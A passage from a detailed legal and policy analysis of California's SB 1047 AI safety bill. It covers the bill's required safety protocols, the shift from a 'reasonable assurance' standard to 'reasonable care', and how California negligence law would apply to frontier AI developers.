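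The April text had nothing like this item, but by early June the bill referred to modifications and new models that "may generate hazardous capabilities". The Assembly committee then deleted the definition of "hazardous capability" but left the phrase in this item, so for some weeks the item depended on a term the bill no longer defined. The August amendments replaced the phrase with a reference to critical harm and extended the item to derivatives.

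It would have been difficult to write a test for item (E) that also satisfied item (B). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, tracks AI self-improvement as a risk. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, argues that the highest threshold in that category comes too late. One sign that a model has crossed it is progress between model generations at five times the earlier pace, sustained for several months. Seven months at that pace would contain nearly three years of ordinary progress. The critique also objects that OpenAI defined neither "generational improvement" nor "several months", and that no outside evaluator had assessed GPT-5.5 in this category.

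A protocol with a threshold like that would have been open to challenge under item (B), because an outsider could not easily tell whether the company had reached it. The critique proposes that a company should halt when its model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two months, as measured by the evaluation group METR and judged by an independent body. That threshold would be easier to check, but success at long tasks is only indirect evidence that a model can build a dangerous successor. A company using it would still have had to justify it under item (A).

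### Shutdown conditions and changes to the protocol

The last four items covered the company's other obligations, its safeguards, the conditions for a shutdown and the procedure for changing the protocol.

Items (F) and (G) overlapped. Item (F) required the developer to describe in detail how it would fulfill its obligations under the whole chapter, including incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Item (G) required it to describe in detail how it would implement the "safeguards and requirements" in section 22603, which was part of the same chapter. The repetition looks like an editing accident. In April, the provision that became item (G) applied only to safeguards due before release, but by July it applied to the whole section and added little to item (F).

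Item (H) required the protocol to describe the conditions for a full shutdown. Item (B) also applied to that description, so "if the model becomes dangerous" would not have been enough. A company could instead have written that it would shut down the model if any copy of the weights left its network without two approvals.

Item (I) required a procedure for modifying the protocol. This mattered because a company might try to escape its own rules by rewriting them. Suppose the filters in the invented clause block only 4,900 requests, and the company lowers the required number to 4,900 the same afternoon. Item (I) would have allowed this if the company followed its amendment procedure, but other parts of the bill would have made it risky. The revised protocol still had to satisfy item (A), and the company had to keep a record of every revision date and publish material changes.

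Earlier drafts also required protocols to meet any further criteria set by the Frontier Model Division, a state office the drafts would have created. The Assembly committee removed this requirement in June, so no agency could have added to the required contents.

### Carrying out and publishing the protocol

The developer had to make sure its staff implemented the protocol "as written". It had to make senior personnel responsible for compliance by employees and contractors, and for monitoring and reporting on the protocol's implementation. The bill did not specify who would receive those reports. The words "as written" left little room for sensible improvisation. If a protocol required a test by a particular outside laboratory and that laboratory closed, the company would have had to amend the protocol before using a different laboratory.

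The developer had to review the protocol every year in light of changes in the model's capabilities and in industry best practice. This yearly review was listed among the duties due before training, probably because of how the bill was amended. The April text imposed the same list "before initiating training" of a covered model "and until" the developer had determined that the model was safe, so the duties continued through training and beyond, and a yearly review made sense among them. The Assembly committee removed the words "and until" when it abolished the exemption for models that developers had judged safe. The list then appeared to have a starting deadline but no duration, although the committee almost certainly did not mean the duties to end when training began.

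Before August 2024, the bill required developers to send their protocols to the Frontier Model Division, but not to publish them. The August amendments required each developer to "conspicuously publish" a redacted copy and send it to the Attorney General, who could demand the full version. The state's public-records law would not have applied to protocols that the Attorney General received. A developer that materially modified its protocol had 30 days to publish and send an updated copy, instead of the earlier ten business days.

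A company would also have had to publish its protocol before training, so the public could have learned from a new protocol that the company was about to train a covered model. Mowshowitz saw this as one of the bill's benefits. The benefit would have been smaller if a company wrote one protocol for all its covered models, because another training run would not necessarily have required a new protocol.

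A developer could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that state or federal law made confidential. In the invented clause, the company could probably have hidden the virology questions and the test requests, since publishing them might help somebody misuse the model and would spoil the test. Hiding the limit of 240 correct answers would have been harder to justify. The company made these judgments first, and ordinary readers could not check them. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, expected the bill's yearly audits to help keep redactions appropriate. He was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

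In an August letter to Governor Newsom, Anthropic (2024) listed mandatory protocols first among the bill's benefits. Several leading developers already had similar policies, but some companies had none, others had been vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from making misleading statements about its policy or test results. Anthropic thought that requiring companies to adopt a protocol and be honest about it, while letting them decide the details, would be "a major improvement, with very little downside."

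The bill's honesty requirement banned false or materially misleading statements about a protocol only if they also violated another state law. Publishing the protocol might have done more for honesty than this ban, because employees, auditors and journalists could have compared a fixed text with what the company did.

### When a company had to specify its tests

The August amendments also changed how much a developer had to decide about testing before training. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments* (2024), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reproduces the July list of ten items the protocol had to contain. The legislature later dropped one of them from the protocol, a requirement to give enough detail for outsiders to replicate the testing procedure.

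| Stage | Text of July 2024 | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Specific tests, the results that would give reasonable assurance of safety, and enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure | A testing procedure that takes reasonable care to evaluate the risk |
| Before release, or use beyond training and evaluation | An assessment of whether the model could cause a critical harm | The same assessment, plus a record of the specific tests and results, detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the procedure |

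Anthropic had asked for a change of this kind. In its July letter, it argued that training runs could last several months, so it was impractical to describe every later test completely and reproducibly before starting. It compared safety policies to "wet clay" and warned that prescribing too much could lock the industry into poor practices. Calvin similarly explained the amendment by saying that testing can be iterative and that a developer might not be able to specify its tests at the outset.

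The LessWrong post had already questioned this reasoning. Its author did not see why precise, reproducible procedures would make the industry settle on bad methods any sooner than vague ones would. The author also doubted that a company could reliably carry out a procedure if describing it precisely would take a lot of extra work.

This second point is convincing for a test that a company is about to run, but less so for one it has not designed yet. During a training run of several months, researchers elsewhere may publish better tests, or an early version of the model may show an ability that nobody had planned to examine. The July text let a company modify its protocol and report the change. But Anthropic was right to object to the requirement that the tests be sufficient from the first day, because it meant a company could not safely start with a partial list and complete it later.

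The amendment went further than the objection required by also removing the duty to decide in advance which results would be good enough. If a company expects its model to answer 150 of the 400 virology questions and the model answers 260, a company that has not yet set a limit will be tempted to decide that the real danger begins at 300. Medical researchers register the outcomes they will measure before a trial begins, partly to guard against this kind of temptation. Item (B) would still have given some protection, since a procedure that left every limit open would hardly have been objective. A better amendment would have let companies add tests during training, as long as they fixed the limit for each test before running it.

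The change also freed companies that only trained and evaluated a model from having to describe their tests in enough detail for the tests to be repeated. Developers had to record and keep their test results and report the outcome of the assessment to the Attorney General. The bill did not require them to publish the results, although Mowshowitz's short summary lists this as a duty.

### How OpenAI's framework compares

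When Anthropic wrote its July letter, it could cite several company policies that resembled the protocol, including its own, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's. At an international summit in Seoul that May, sixteen companies had also promised to publish such frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a useful comparison because it covers AI self-improvement, the subject of item (E). The table uses the second version, from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

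| Item in SB 1047 | Closest match in OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|
| (A) Adequate protections | OpenAI will not deploy highly capable models until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm |
| (B) Requirements that outsiders can check | OpenAI aims for measurable thresholds, but critics dispute that the one for self-improvement is measurable |
| (C) Testing procedure | OpenAI compares models with "High" and "Critical" thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement |
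| (D) Post-training modifications | Tests try to approximate what a capable attacker could get out of the model |
| (E) Modifying or creating models | Self-improvement has its own High and Critical thresholds |
| (F) Obligations under the law | A separate document from 2026 explains how OpenAI's practices fit California and European Union rules |
| (G) Safeguards | The framework describes the kinds of safeguards OpenAI expects to need and how it will confirm that they are sufficient |
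| (H) Conditions for a full shutdown | OpenAI halts further development at a Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| (I) Procedure for changes | An internal advisory group reviews changes, and the company's leadership decides |

On paper, the protocol the bill required and large developers' existing safety policies have much the same contents, which supports the view of Anthropic and the bill's sponsors that these developers could have complied without inventing a new kind of document. The two match most closely on testing and less closely on shutdown, because halting development does not necessarily stop copies that are already running.

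OpenAI's promises also depend heavily on how it deploys a model. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, High capability in biology or cybersecurity triggers security controls, and deploying such a model externally also triggers safeguards against misuse. For models with High cybersecurity capability, large-scale internal deployment probably also triggers safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions. SB 1047 set no minimum scale for internal use, so even one team's ordinary work with a model would have required safeguards.

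According to the same analysis, OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. That became a practical problem in 2026, when OpenAI concluded it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model. Item (A) would have made it risky to leave such a response for later, because the protocol had to specify adequate protections before training began. A developer could have defended the omission if it had good reason to think the model would stay below the Critical threshold. Otherwise it would have had to write its response before knowing whether it would need one.

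The greatest difference is that a company can weaken a voluntary framework whenever it likes. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released a substantially different third version, which it introduced as a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026). By 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, with sections on risk reports, redactions and external review. SB 1047 would have allowed a company to revise its protocol just as often, but every version would have had to contain all nine items and protections good enough to meet the duty of reasonable care.

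## How "reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care"

For six months, the bill required a company's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety. In the bill's last few weeks, item (A) measured the protocol against a duty of reasonable care instead. A developer that wanted an exemption from most of the bill's duties had to meet a stricter test, but the legislature first relaxed that test and then removed the exemption.

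| Text dated (2024) | What the developer had to show | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | The model has no hazardous capability (for a "positive safety determination") | "reasonably exclude the possibility" |
| 16 April | The same (for a "limited duty exemption") | "reasonably exclude the possibility" |
| 5 June | The same (for the same exemption) | "provide reasonable assurance" |
| 20 June | Following the protocol will keep the developer from producing an unreasonably risky model (no exemption) | "provides reasonable assurance" |
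| 19 August | The protocol's measures would satisfy the developer's duty | "reasonable care" |

### The positive safety determination

As Wiener introduced it, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination" about a model. To make one, the developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or "may come close" to having one, leaving a margin for safety and allowing for changes that people might make to the model after training. A hazardous capability was, roughly, the ability to enable a critical harm that would be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model.

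This test was demanding because a model failed it if there was a real possibility that it might come close to having a dangerous ability. Only the word "reasonably" softened the test, and the draft did not explain how small a possibility a developer could ignore. A company that was 97 percent confident that its model would pass could not have known whether that was enough.

A developer could also make the determination if it expected the model to score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model below the bill's threshold that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities. Few companies would spend that much computing power on a model they expected to be worse than a smaller one, so this shortcut would have helped mainly with specialized or experimental models. A developer could instead compare its model with one that already had a positive determination, which was probably more useful.

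A developer that made the determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury and was then exempt from most of the other duties. If a developer could not make the determination, it could train the model under those duties and try again by testing the finished model. The option to try again is another reason to doubt the California Chamber of Commerce's claim that the exemption put developers in a "catch-22."

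The February bill already used the phrase "reasonable assurance" in its clause on protocols. A protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that a developer who followed it would either not produce a model with a hazardous capability or have safeguards "sufficient to prevent critical harms." Developers who claimed that their models needed no special precautions faced a stricter standard, since they had to exclude the possibility of danger. Even developers who took precautions had to specify tests that could meet this stricter standard.

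### The limited duty exemption

By 8 April, the California Legislature had added protection for honest mistakes. A developer that wrongly made a positive determination in good faith would still count as complying if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary duties. The 16 April text renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" but kept the test. The new name was more accurate, since a model that failed the test was not necessarily unsafe.

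On 5 June the California Legislature relaxed the test, requiring a developer to provide reasonable assurance of safety instead of excluding the possibility of danger. The same draft also eased the clause on protocols. In February safeguards had to prevent critical harms outright, but now they had to prevent only an "unreasonable risk" of those harms.

The June text also borrowed foreseeability, one of the main questions in a negligence case, two months before the bill adopted "reasonable care." An exemption was unreasonable if the developer had overlooked a "reasonably foreseeable" risk, or a foreseeable weakness in its tests, that made its determination wrong. A risk counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or a recognized standards or testing body, had identified it by the time of release. A developer would therefore have had a good defense if it missed a danger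 that nobody else had noticed.

The new test for the exemption lasted fifteen days. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection abolished the exemption at its hearing on 18 June, and the amended bill appeared two days later. The committee also deleted a clause that required developers not to start training a model if an unreasonable risk remained. It kept "reasonable assurance" in the clause on protocols, where it had been since February. Every developer of a covered model now had to meet that standard.

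### What "reasonable assurance" means

Reasonable assurance is a standard term in auditing. An auditor tries to obtain reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, which is an error large enough to mislead investors. American auditing standards describe this as a high but not absolute level of assurance. Accountants also offer "limited assurance," for which they mostly ask questions and compare figures, then report whether they noticed anything wrong.

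Auditors often plan their work with a simple product:

chance of a wrong opinion = chance that the accounts contain a material error × chance that the audit misses it.

If an auditor thinks there is a 40 percent chance of a material error and will accept a 4 percent chance of missing one, the audit must catch at least nine errors in ten. The auditor can do more checks when the accounts look riskier, so the standard sets how strong the evidence must be rather than a fixed amount of work.

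The bill never adopted the auditing definition. Its only definition of the phrase, added on 5 June, was that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty." This is consistent with the auditing sense, but it sets no minimum level of confidence, so even 60 percent confidence that a model was safe could fit the definition. A court would surely have required more than that and might have looked to auditing for guidance, but the bill did not direct it to do so. The enrolled bill dropped the definition along with the phrase. It did not define "reasonable care," though it listed four considerations for courts to weigh.

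The comparison with auditing also shows why the standard worried developers. An auditor checks accounts against detailed accounting rules and has long experience of the mistakes companies make. Nobody had comparable rules or experience for dangerous abilities in AI models. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to lawmakers that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist," according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a body of the Council of Europe. He was describing the bill in general, but his complaint fits "reasonable assurance" well. Two years later, CalCPA (2026), which represents California's accountants, still described assurance for AI as an emerging field whose criteria and expected levels of assurance were being worked out.

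### Objections to the old wording

Removing the exemption resolved only part of the California Chamber of Commerce's "catch-22" complaint, because the protocol still had to provide reasonable assurance before training began. The remaining complaint was weaker, since a protocol could rely on safeguards and later testing, while the exemption depended on the model being harmless. The Chamber also called the bill's requirements "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible."

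Dean Ball, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a George Mason University think tank, objected that the exemption applied the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a new technology until they have evidence it is safe. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, a commentary written while the exemption was still in the bill, replies that it was only an "escape clause." By default, a developer secured its model during training and showed afterward that the model was safe.

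This reply is right about the exemption but understates the default duties. Under the drafts from February to early June, a developer without an exemption still needed a protocol that provided reasonable assurance, and it could not start training if an unreasonable risk remained. Ball's description therefore also partly fitted the ordinary duties. It fitted them less well after the committee deleted the ban on starting training, but the developer still had to have grounds for confidence before it began.

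### The July and August texts compared

Wiener announced the change to reasonable care on 15 August, and the amended text followed on 19 August, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. The table compares the enrolled bill with the text that the Assembly privacy committee approved in June. The clause on protocols still had its June wording in July, when Foley & Lardner summarized the bill.

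| Subject | Committee text of June 2024 | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol, item (A) | If followed, "provides reasonable assurance that the developer will not produce" an unreasonably risky model | Specifies measures that would meet "the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" one |
| Testing, item (C) | Tests and results sufficient to provide reasonable assurance | A procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" the risk |
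| Other steps before training | "Implement other reasonable measures" | "Take reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures" |
| Safeguards before release | "Implement reasonable safeguards" | "Take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" |
| Ban on use or release | Applies if there is an unreasonable risk that the model "can cause or enable" a critical harm | Applies if there is an unreasonable risk that the model "will cause or materially enable" one |

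Under the July wording of item (A), a court would have examined whether the protocol justified confidence that the developer would avoid producing an unreasonably risky model. If it did not, the protocol would have been inadequate, however much work had gone into it. Under the enrolled wording, the court would have examined the developer's conduct, and the protocol would have been adequate if it contained the measures a careful developer would take. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* also reads the final bill as imposing a duty to take reasonable care "in creating and following" a protocol.

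The clauses on safeguards and other measures changed in a similar way, although they had never mentioned assurance. Under the earlier wording, a developer with poor safeguards had not implemented "reasonable safeguards," whatever the reason. Under the enrolled bill, the developer could argue that it had taken reasonable care to build good safeguards and that they had failed for reasons it could not have discovered.

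Item (A) also referred to "the developer's duty" to avoid producing a dangerous model as if that duty already existed, but no other clause in section 22603 stated it in those terms. The closest was the catch-all on "other appropriate measures." The drafters may have been referring to developers' existing duty under negligence law, or they may have meant to create the duty by mentioning it in item (A).

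### The sponsors' reasons

Calvin, giving the sponsors' explanation, wrote that models can behave in unexpected ways and developers cannot foresee every harm. He thought the new wording made it clearer that the bill was about testing and reducing risks, and he noted that reasonable care is the most common standard in tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* adds that developers were already liable if they failed to take reasonable care, and that the bill "provides more clarity than existing tort law."

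Reasonable care had the advantage of familiarity. Courts have applied it to all kinds of activities, while no court had decided what reasonable assurance meant for an AI model. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) also called reasonable care "well-established" and named following NIST safety standards as one of its elements. The enrolled bill only required developers to consider NIST's guidance, in a separate clause, and did not list the guidance among the four considerations for judging reasonable care.

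Calvin's first reason suggests that the change was more than a clarification. If developers needed relief because some harms cannot be foreseen, the old wording must have exposed them to liability for failing to rule out those harms. The sponsors could have kept "reasonable assurance" and defined it more fully if they had only wanted clarity. The change also followed Anthropic's July request for amendments.

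### How much the change mattered

Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, called reasonable care "a more relaxed standard." He considered some of the August amendments compromises that weakened the bill's protections to meet objections. *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, also describes the new language as a relaxation. The sponsors instead emphasized that the final standard restated a duty developers already had. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill listed it as existing law.

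Both accounts can be true because they compare the enrolled bill with different things. The August amendments lowered the standard in the July text, so a developer no longer needed evidence strong enough to support a conclusion about safety. The new standard required about the same level of care as existing negligence law, though the bill added written protocols, audits and state enforcement.

It is harder to tell how much the change weakened the standard. Reasonable assurance never required certainty, and after June it applied only to unreasonable risks. The committee's June text would also have required a state office to draft model jury instructions for cases under the bill. The office would have had to consider how rigorous the developer's protocol was, how it compared with those of similar developers, whether the developer had followed it, and how carefully the developer had investigated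 the risks. The enrolled bill listed nearly the same factors for judging reasonable care, so a jury under the earlier text might also have spent much of its time on the developer's conduct. However, judges would not have had to adopt the instructions, and the statute would still have required "reasonable assurance".

### A careful developer that cannot show its model is safe

The two standards differ most for a company that has done everything a careful firm would do and still does not know whether its model is dangerous. In this invented case, a company plans a large training run. Judging from smaller models, it puts the chance that the new one will be able to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon at 20 percent. It hires the best outside testers it can find, but they expect even the best available tests to miss this ability half the time. The chance that the company will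 end up with a dangerous model that passes its tests is

20% × 50% = 10%.

The company also plans to filter requests for dangerous information, but it cannot estimate how often determined attackers would get around the filters. None of its competitors has better tests or better filters.

Under the July text, the company would probably have broken the law by starting to train. It could argue that an attack is less likely than the 10 percent chance of an undetected ability, because someone would still have to obtain the model's help and use it successfully. That argument would succeed if the company had good evidence that its security and filters made the remaining risk very small. But it does not know how well the filters work, so its protocol cannot provide much assurance about them. Working harder on the same tests would not help, so the company would have to train a less capable model,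 remove dangerous material from the training data, or wait for better tests. If new tests missed the ability only one time in twenty, the chance of an undetected ability would fall from 10 percent to 1 percent.

People who feared catastrophic risks could regard this result as the purpose of the law, since the public should not have to bear a danger that nobody can measure. A developer could answer that the same rule might stop every advanced project, including many that would prove harmless. The choice between the two standards depends largely on who should bear the consequences of this uncertainty. The developer bore them under reasonable assurance, but under reasonable care it did so only if a careful company would have learned more or stopped.

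The enrolled bill would therefore have given the company a better defense, because the company used the best tests available and its competitors could do no better. But a careful person sometimes has to stop. An engineer who cannot tell whether a bridge will hold does not open it to traffic, even if no other engineer could tell either. A court could have decided that no careful developer would start this training run without better tests, and the company would then have lost under either wording. The court could also have accepted that training the model in a secure building was reasonable and that the time to stop, if necessary, was before release.

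The August change would have mattered less at release. The ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model did not depend on reasonable care in either version of the bill, so the company could have complied with item (A), trained its model lawfully, and still been barred from releasing it. But to enforce the ban, the Attorney General would have had to show that the risk was unreasonable, and the company's ignorance would not automatically have proved that. The Attorney General could have argued that a 10 percent chance of releasing a model with this ability, behind filters of unknown strength, was unreasonable in itself because the result could be mass casualties.

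The new wording might have been stricter for some developers. A company might have strong evidence that its model is too weak to be dangerous, yet skip a cheap test that all its competitors run. Under the July wording of item (A), that evidence could have been enough. Under the enrolled wording, the Attorney General could have argued that a careful developer would also have run the test.

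## What reasonable care would have required of a developer

The enrolled bill did not define reasonable care, so courts would have looked to California negligence law for its meaning. The basic rule is the duty of "ordinary care or skill" in *Civil Code section 1714*, which dates from 1872 and applies to new activities even if the legislature has not named them.

Nakase Wade's *401. Basic Standard of Care*, a law firm's copy of the standard jury instruction, defines negligence as doing something that a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation, or failing to do something that such a person would do. The notes to the instruction quote a 1994 California Supreme Court decision that calls for care "commensurate with the risk posed by the conduct." A developer that connects an untested model to the internet would therefore have to watch it more closely than one that tests it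 on an isolated machine.

Reasonable care does not depend on a developer's own idea of carefulness. Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that the law would expect every AI developer, from unpaid hobbyist to paid expert, to know what a prudent developer knows. Ignorance of a common technique would be no excuse, but a developer would not have to adopt the latest research before it was well established in practice.

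### Whether a developer owes care to strangers

A court must also decide whether the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care. The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Rowland v. Christian* (1968). James Rowland was a guest in Nancy Christian's apartment when a cracked faucet handle broke in his hand, severing tendons and nerves. She had told her landlords about the crack but, by his account, had not warned him. Older law gave social guests less protection than business visitors. The court rejected that distinction and treated ordinary care as the general rule, with exceptions only where a statute or public policy clearly supports them.

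The court listed the main factors for deciding whether to make an exception:

- how foreseeable the harm was, and how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered injury;
- how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to the injury;
- how much moral blame attaches to that conduct;
- whether liability would help to prevent future harm;
- how heavy a burden the duty would place on the defendant, and what it would mean for the community;
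- whether insurance is available, common and affordable.

These factors determine whether a duty exists, which courts decide before asking how much care it requires. A developer might argue for an exception if a stranger used its model in an attack. Foreseeability would weaken that argument, because SB 1047 required developers to tell the Attorney General what critical harms their models might reasonably cause. The developer could answer that its connection to the injury was loose, since a criminal chose to carry out the attack. The question of duty would hardly have arisen in a suit by the state under SB 1047, because the bill itself referred to "the developer's duty to take reasonable care." The question would have mattered more to victims suing on their own.

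### Hand's formula

In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the federal appeals judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of how to decide whether someone should have taken a precaution. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak.

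Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He reasoned that the wartime harbor was crowded and work there was hurried, so it was fair to expect the company to keep someone aboard during working hours.

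California courts do not have to follow Hand, and the standard instruction does not include his formula. But the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 420. Negligence per se* quotes a state case that "weighs the benefits and burdens of accident precautions," which is much the same comparison. The court used it to decide whether to excuse someone who had broken a safety law. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that legal scholars disagree about how far the formula defines negligence. *Unsettled Law* (2024) considers the formula the best way to understand harms from AI.

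Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the useful comparison is between the cost of a precaution and the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a developer could spend $20 million on better filters, which would cut the chance of a $5 billion harm from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The expected saving is

(1% − 0.5%) × $5 billion = $25 million.

The expected saving is more than the filters cost, so reasonable care requires them. If the filters would cut the chance by only 0.3 percentage points, the expected saving is $15 million and the developer may leave them out. The filters become required at a reduction of 0.4 points.

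Nobody can yet measure such small differences in the risk from an AI model. By a standard statistical calculation, an experiment would need about 4,700 models with the filters and 4,700 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Only a handful of companies train models of this size. A court would have to rely on expert judgment, and experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten. The table shows a case where everyone agrees that the filters would halve the risk but disagrees about how large it was to begin with.

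| Chance of harm without the filters | Chance with the filters | Expected saving | Are the $20 million filters required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | $250 million | Yes |
| 1% | 0.5% | $25 million | Yes |
| 0.8% | 0.4% | $20 million | Exactly at the limit |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | $2.5 million | No |

The size of the harm is uncertain too. If a court valued each life at $10 million, an attack that killed 10,000 people would be a loss of $100 billion. The same filters would be worth buying if they cut the chance of an attack by 0.02 percentage points, or one in 5,000. For even larger harms, the formula is little help. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article about a feared disaster at a particle collider, warns that cost-benefit analysis "blows up" in such cases. If the possible loss is the whole world, a minute probability can justify almost any expense, and nobody can check the probability.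 The bill's critical harms started far below that level but had no upper limit.

The burden of a precaution can include costs to other people. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to stricter forms of liability partly because it better accounts for the benefits that risky activities bring to others. If the filters also blocked medical researchers and cost the public $10 million in lost work, their total burden would be $30 million. Reasonable care would then no longer require them, because their burden would exceed the expected saving of $25 million.

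This uncertainty matters much less for cheap precautions. Suppose it costs $200,000 to require two people to approve access to a model's weights. If that lowers the chance of a $5 billion harm by at least 0.004 percentage points, or one in 25,000, it is worth doing. Almost any expert would accept that it does. Under a reasonable care standard, developers would therefore have had fairly clear guidance on cheap, familiar precautions but poor guidance on expensive, untried ones.

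### The four considerations in the bill

Section 22606(b) listed four "relevant but not conclusive" considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. All of them concerned the developer's protocol or handling of risk, and none mentioned the cost of precautions or the probability of harm. By contrast, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1001. Basic Duty of Care* (2025), a jury instruction for cases about unsafe property, includes the likelihood of harm among its factors. A court could still have weighed costs and probabilities under SB 1047, because the bill's list was not exclusive.

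Courts would have needed expert witnesses to judge the details of a developer's safety protocol, such as whether it set its limits too high. Even a developer with an excellent protocol could have lost its case if it ignored an obvious danger the protocol did not cover.

A court would also have considered how faithfully the developer followed its protocol. The word "faithfully" suggests a more lenient standard than the separate duty to implement the protocol "as written." If a developer went ahead even though its filters had blocked one fewer test request than the protocol required, a court could still have found that it took reasonable care. Following a weak protocol perfectly would have been a poorer defense, because the court would also have considered the protocol's quality.

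A court could ask whether a developer's safety protocol was better or worse than the protocols of companies with "comparably powerful" models. The bill did not explain how to compare models' power. Ramakrishnan names five companies as leading examples of those that dominate frontier development, so a developer might have had only four close rivals, and the developer of the strongest model might have had no equal. The comparison also covered how developers implemented their protocols, which is hard for outsiders to see. The Attorney General could demand unredacted protocols and audit reports from every developer, but a defendant would have had only the published versions of its rivals' documents unless a court made the state share what it had.

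**How rigorously the developer investigated its risks.** Ramakrishnan sees a serious flaw in relying on lawsuits, because they discourage developers from looking for dangers and disclosing them. This consideration addressed that flaw. *Operational Agency* (2026), an article on tracing blame for harm by AI systems, notes that courts admit a company's safety reports and risk analyses as evidence that it could foresee a harm. A company that runs fewer tests therefore produces less evidence against itself, but under SB 1047 its failure to investigate would also have counted against it. This would have weakened the incentive to avoid finding dangers but not removed it, because a company that found one would still have had to pay to deal with it.

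### When the whole industry is careless

The comparison with other developers raises the question of whether a company can be negligent while doing what everyone else does. Hand answered it in the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia toward New York when a gale caught them off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed weather warnings that should have led them to take shelter.

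Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios. Hand did not accept this as an excuse, because a suitable radio cost little and was reasonably reliable. In a passage that Jim Whitney reproduces for an economics course, Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a collection of citations to the case, shows that later courts still quote his conclusion that "courts must in the end say what is required."

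California law is similar. The California Court of Appeal has held that industry custom is evidence for the jury but does not set the legal standard. The state's Supreme Court gave Hand's reason in a 2018 case about product design. According to the law firm Severson's summary, manufacturers generally cannot use custom to show they acted reasonably, because all of them may be behind on safety.

On this reasoning, a developer that let researchers keep model weights on their laptops could not have defended itself by showing that its competitors did the same. But the radios were already on sale and known to work, so the case gives less help to a prosecutor who argues that a developer should have used an expensive safety technique that nobody has tried on a large model. Hand also left some room for custom in *Carroll Towing*, where he did not decide whether a barge needed an attendant at night.

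SB 1047 gave industry practice a definite but limited role. It required developers to consider "industry best practices," presumably those of the more careful companies, and it made the comparison between protocols relevant in every case. This could have raised standards. Suppose five developers have similar protocols and one adds the $20 million filters. Anyone who reads the published copies can now see that the other four protocols are inferior in that respect. This gives the other four companies a reason to buy the filters even if experts still disagree about how well they work.

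The same comparison could have kept standards low. The company considering the filters would have known that adding them might raise what courts expected of every developer, including itself, and that removing them later would be awkward. If no company went first, all five protocols would have remained comparable, even without any agreement to hold back. The Attorney General could have argued, as in *The T. J. Hooper*, that the whole industry was careless, but many of the people best qualified to testify would have worked in that industry.

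Choi suggests that the law might do better to defer to custom, as it does for doctors and lawyers. Doctors are usually liable only if they depart from established practice, which can be that of a respectable minority. He thinks this arguably suits AI because methods are changing quickly, and experts would still have to state the industry's customs in court. His proposal would have made comparison with rivals nearly conclusive. That seems risky when so few companies would set the custom and all of them would save money if it were undemanding. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites the tugboat case for the opposite approach, in which knowledge of potential risks guides what counts as reasonable.

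### What made a risk "unreasonable"

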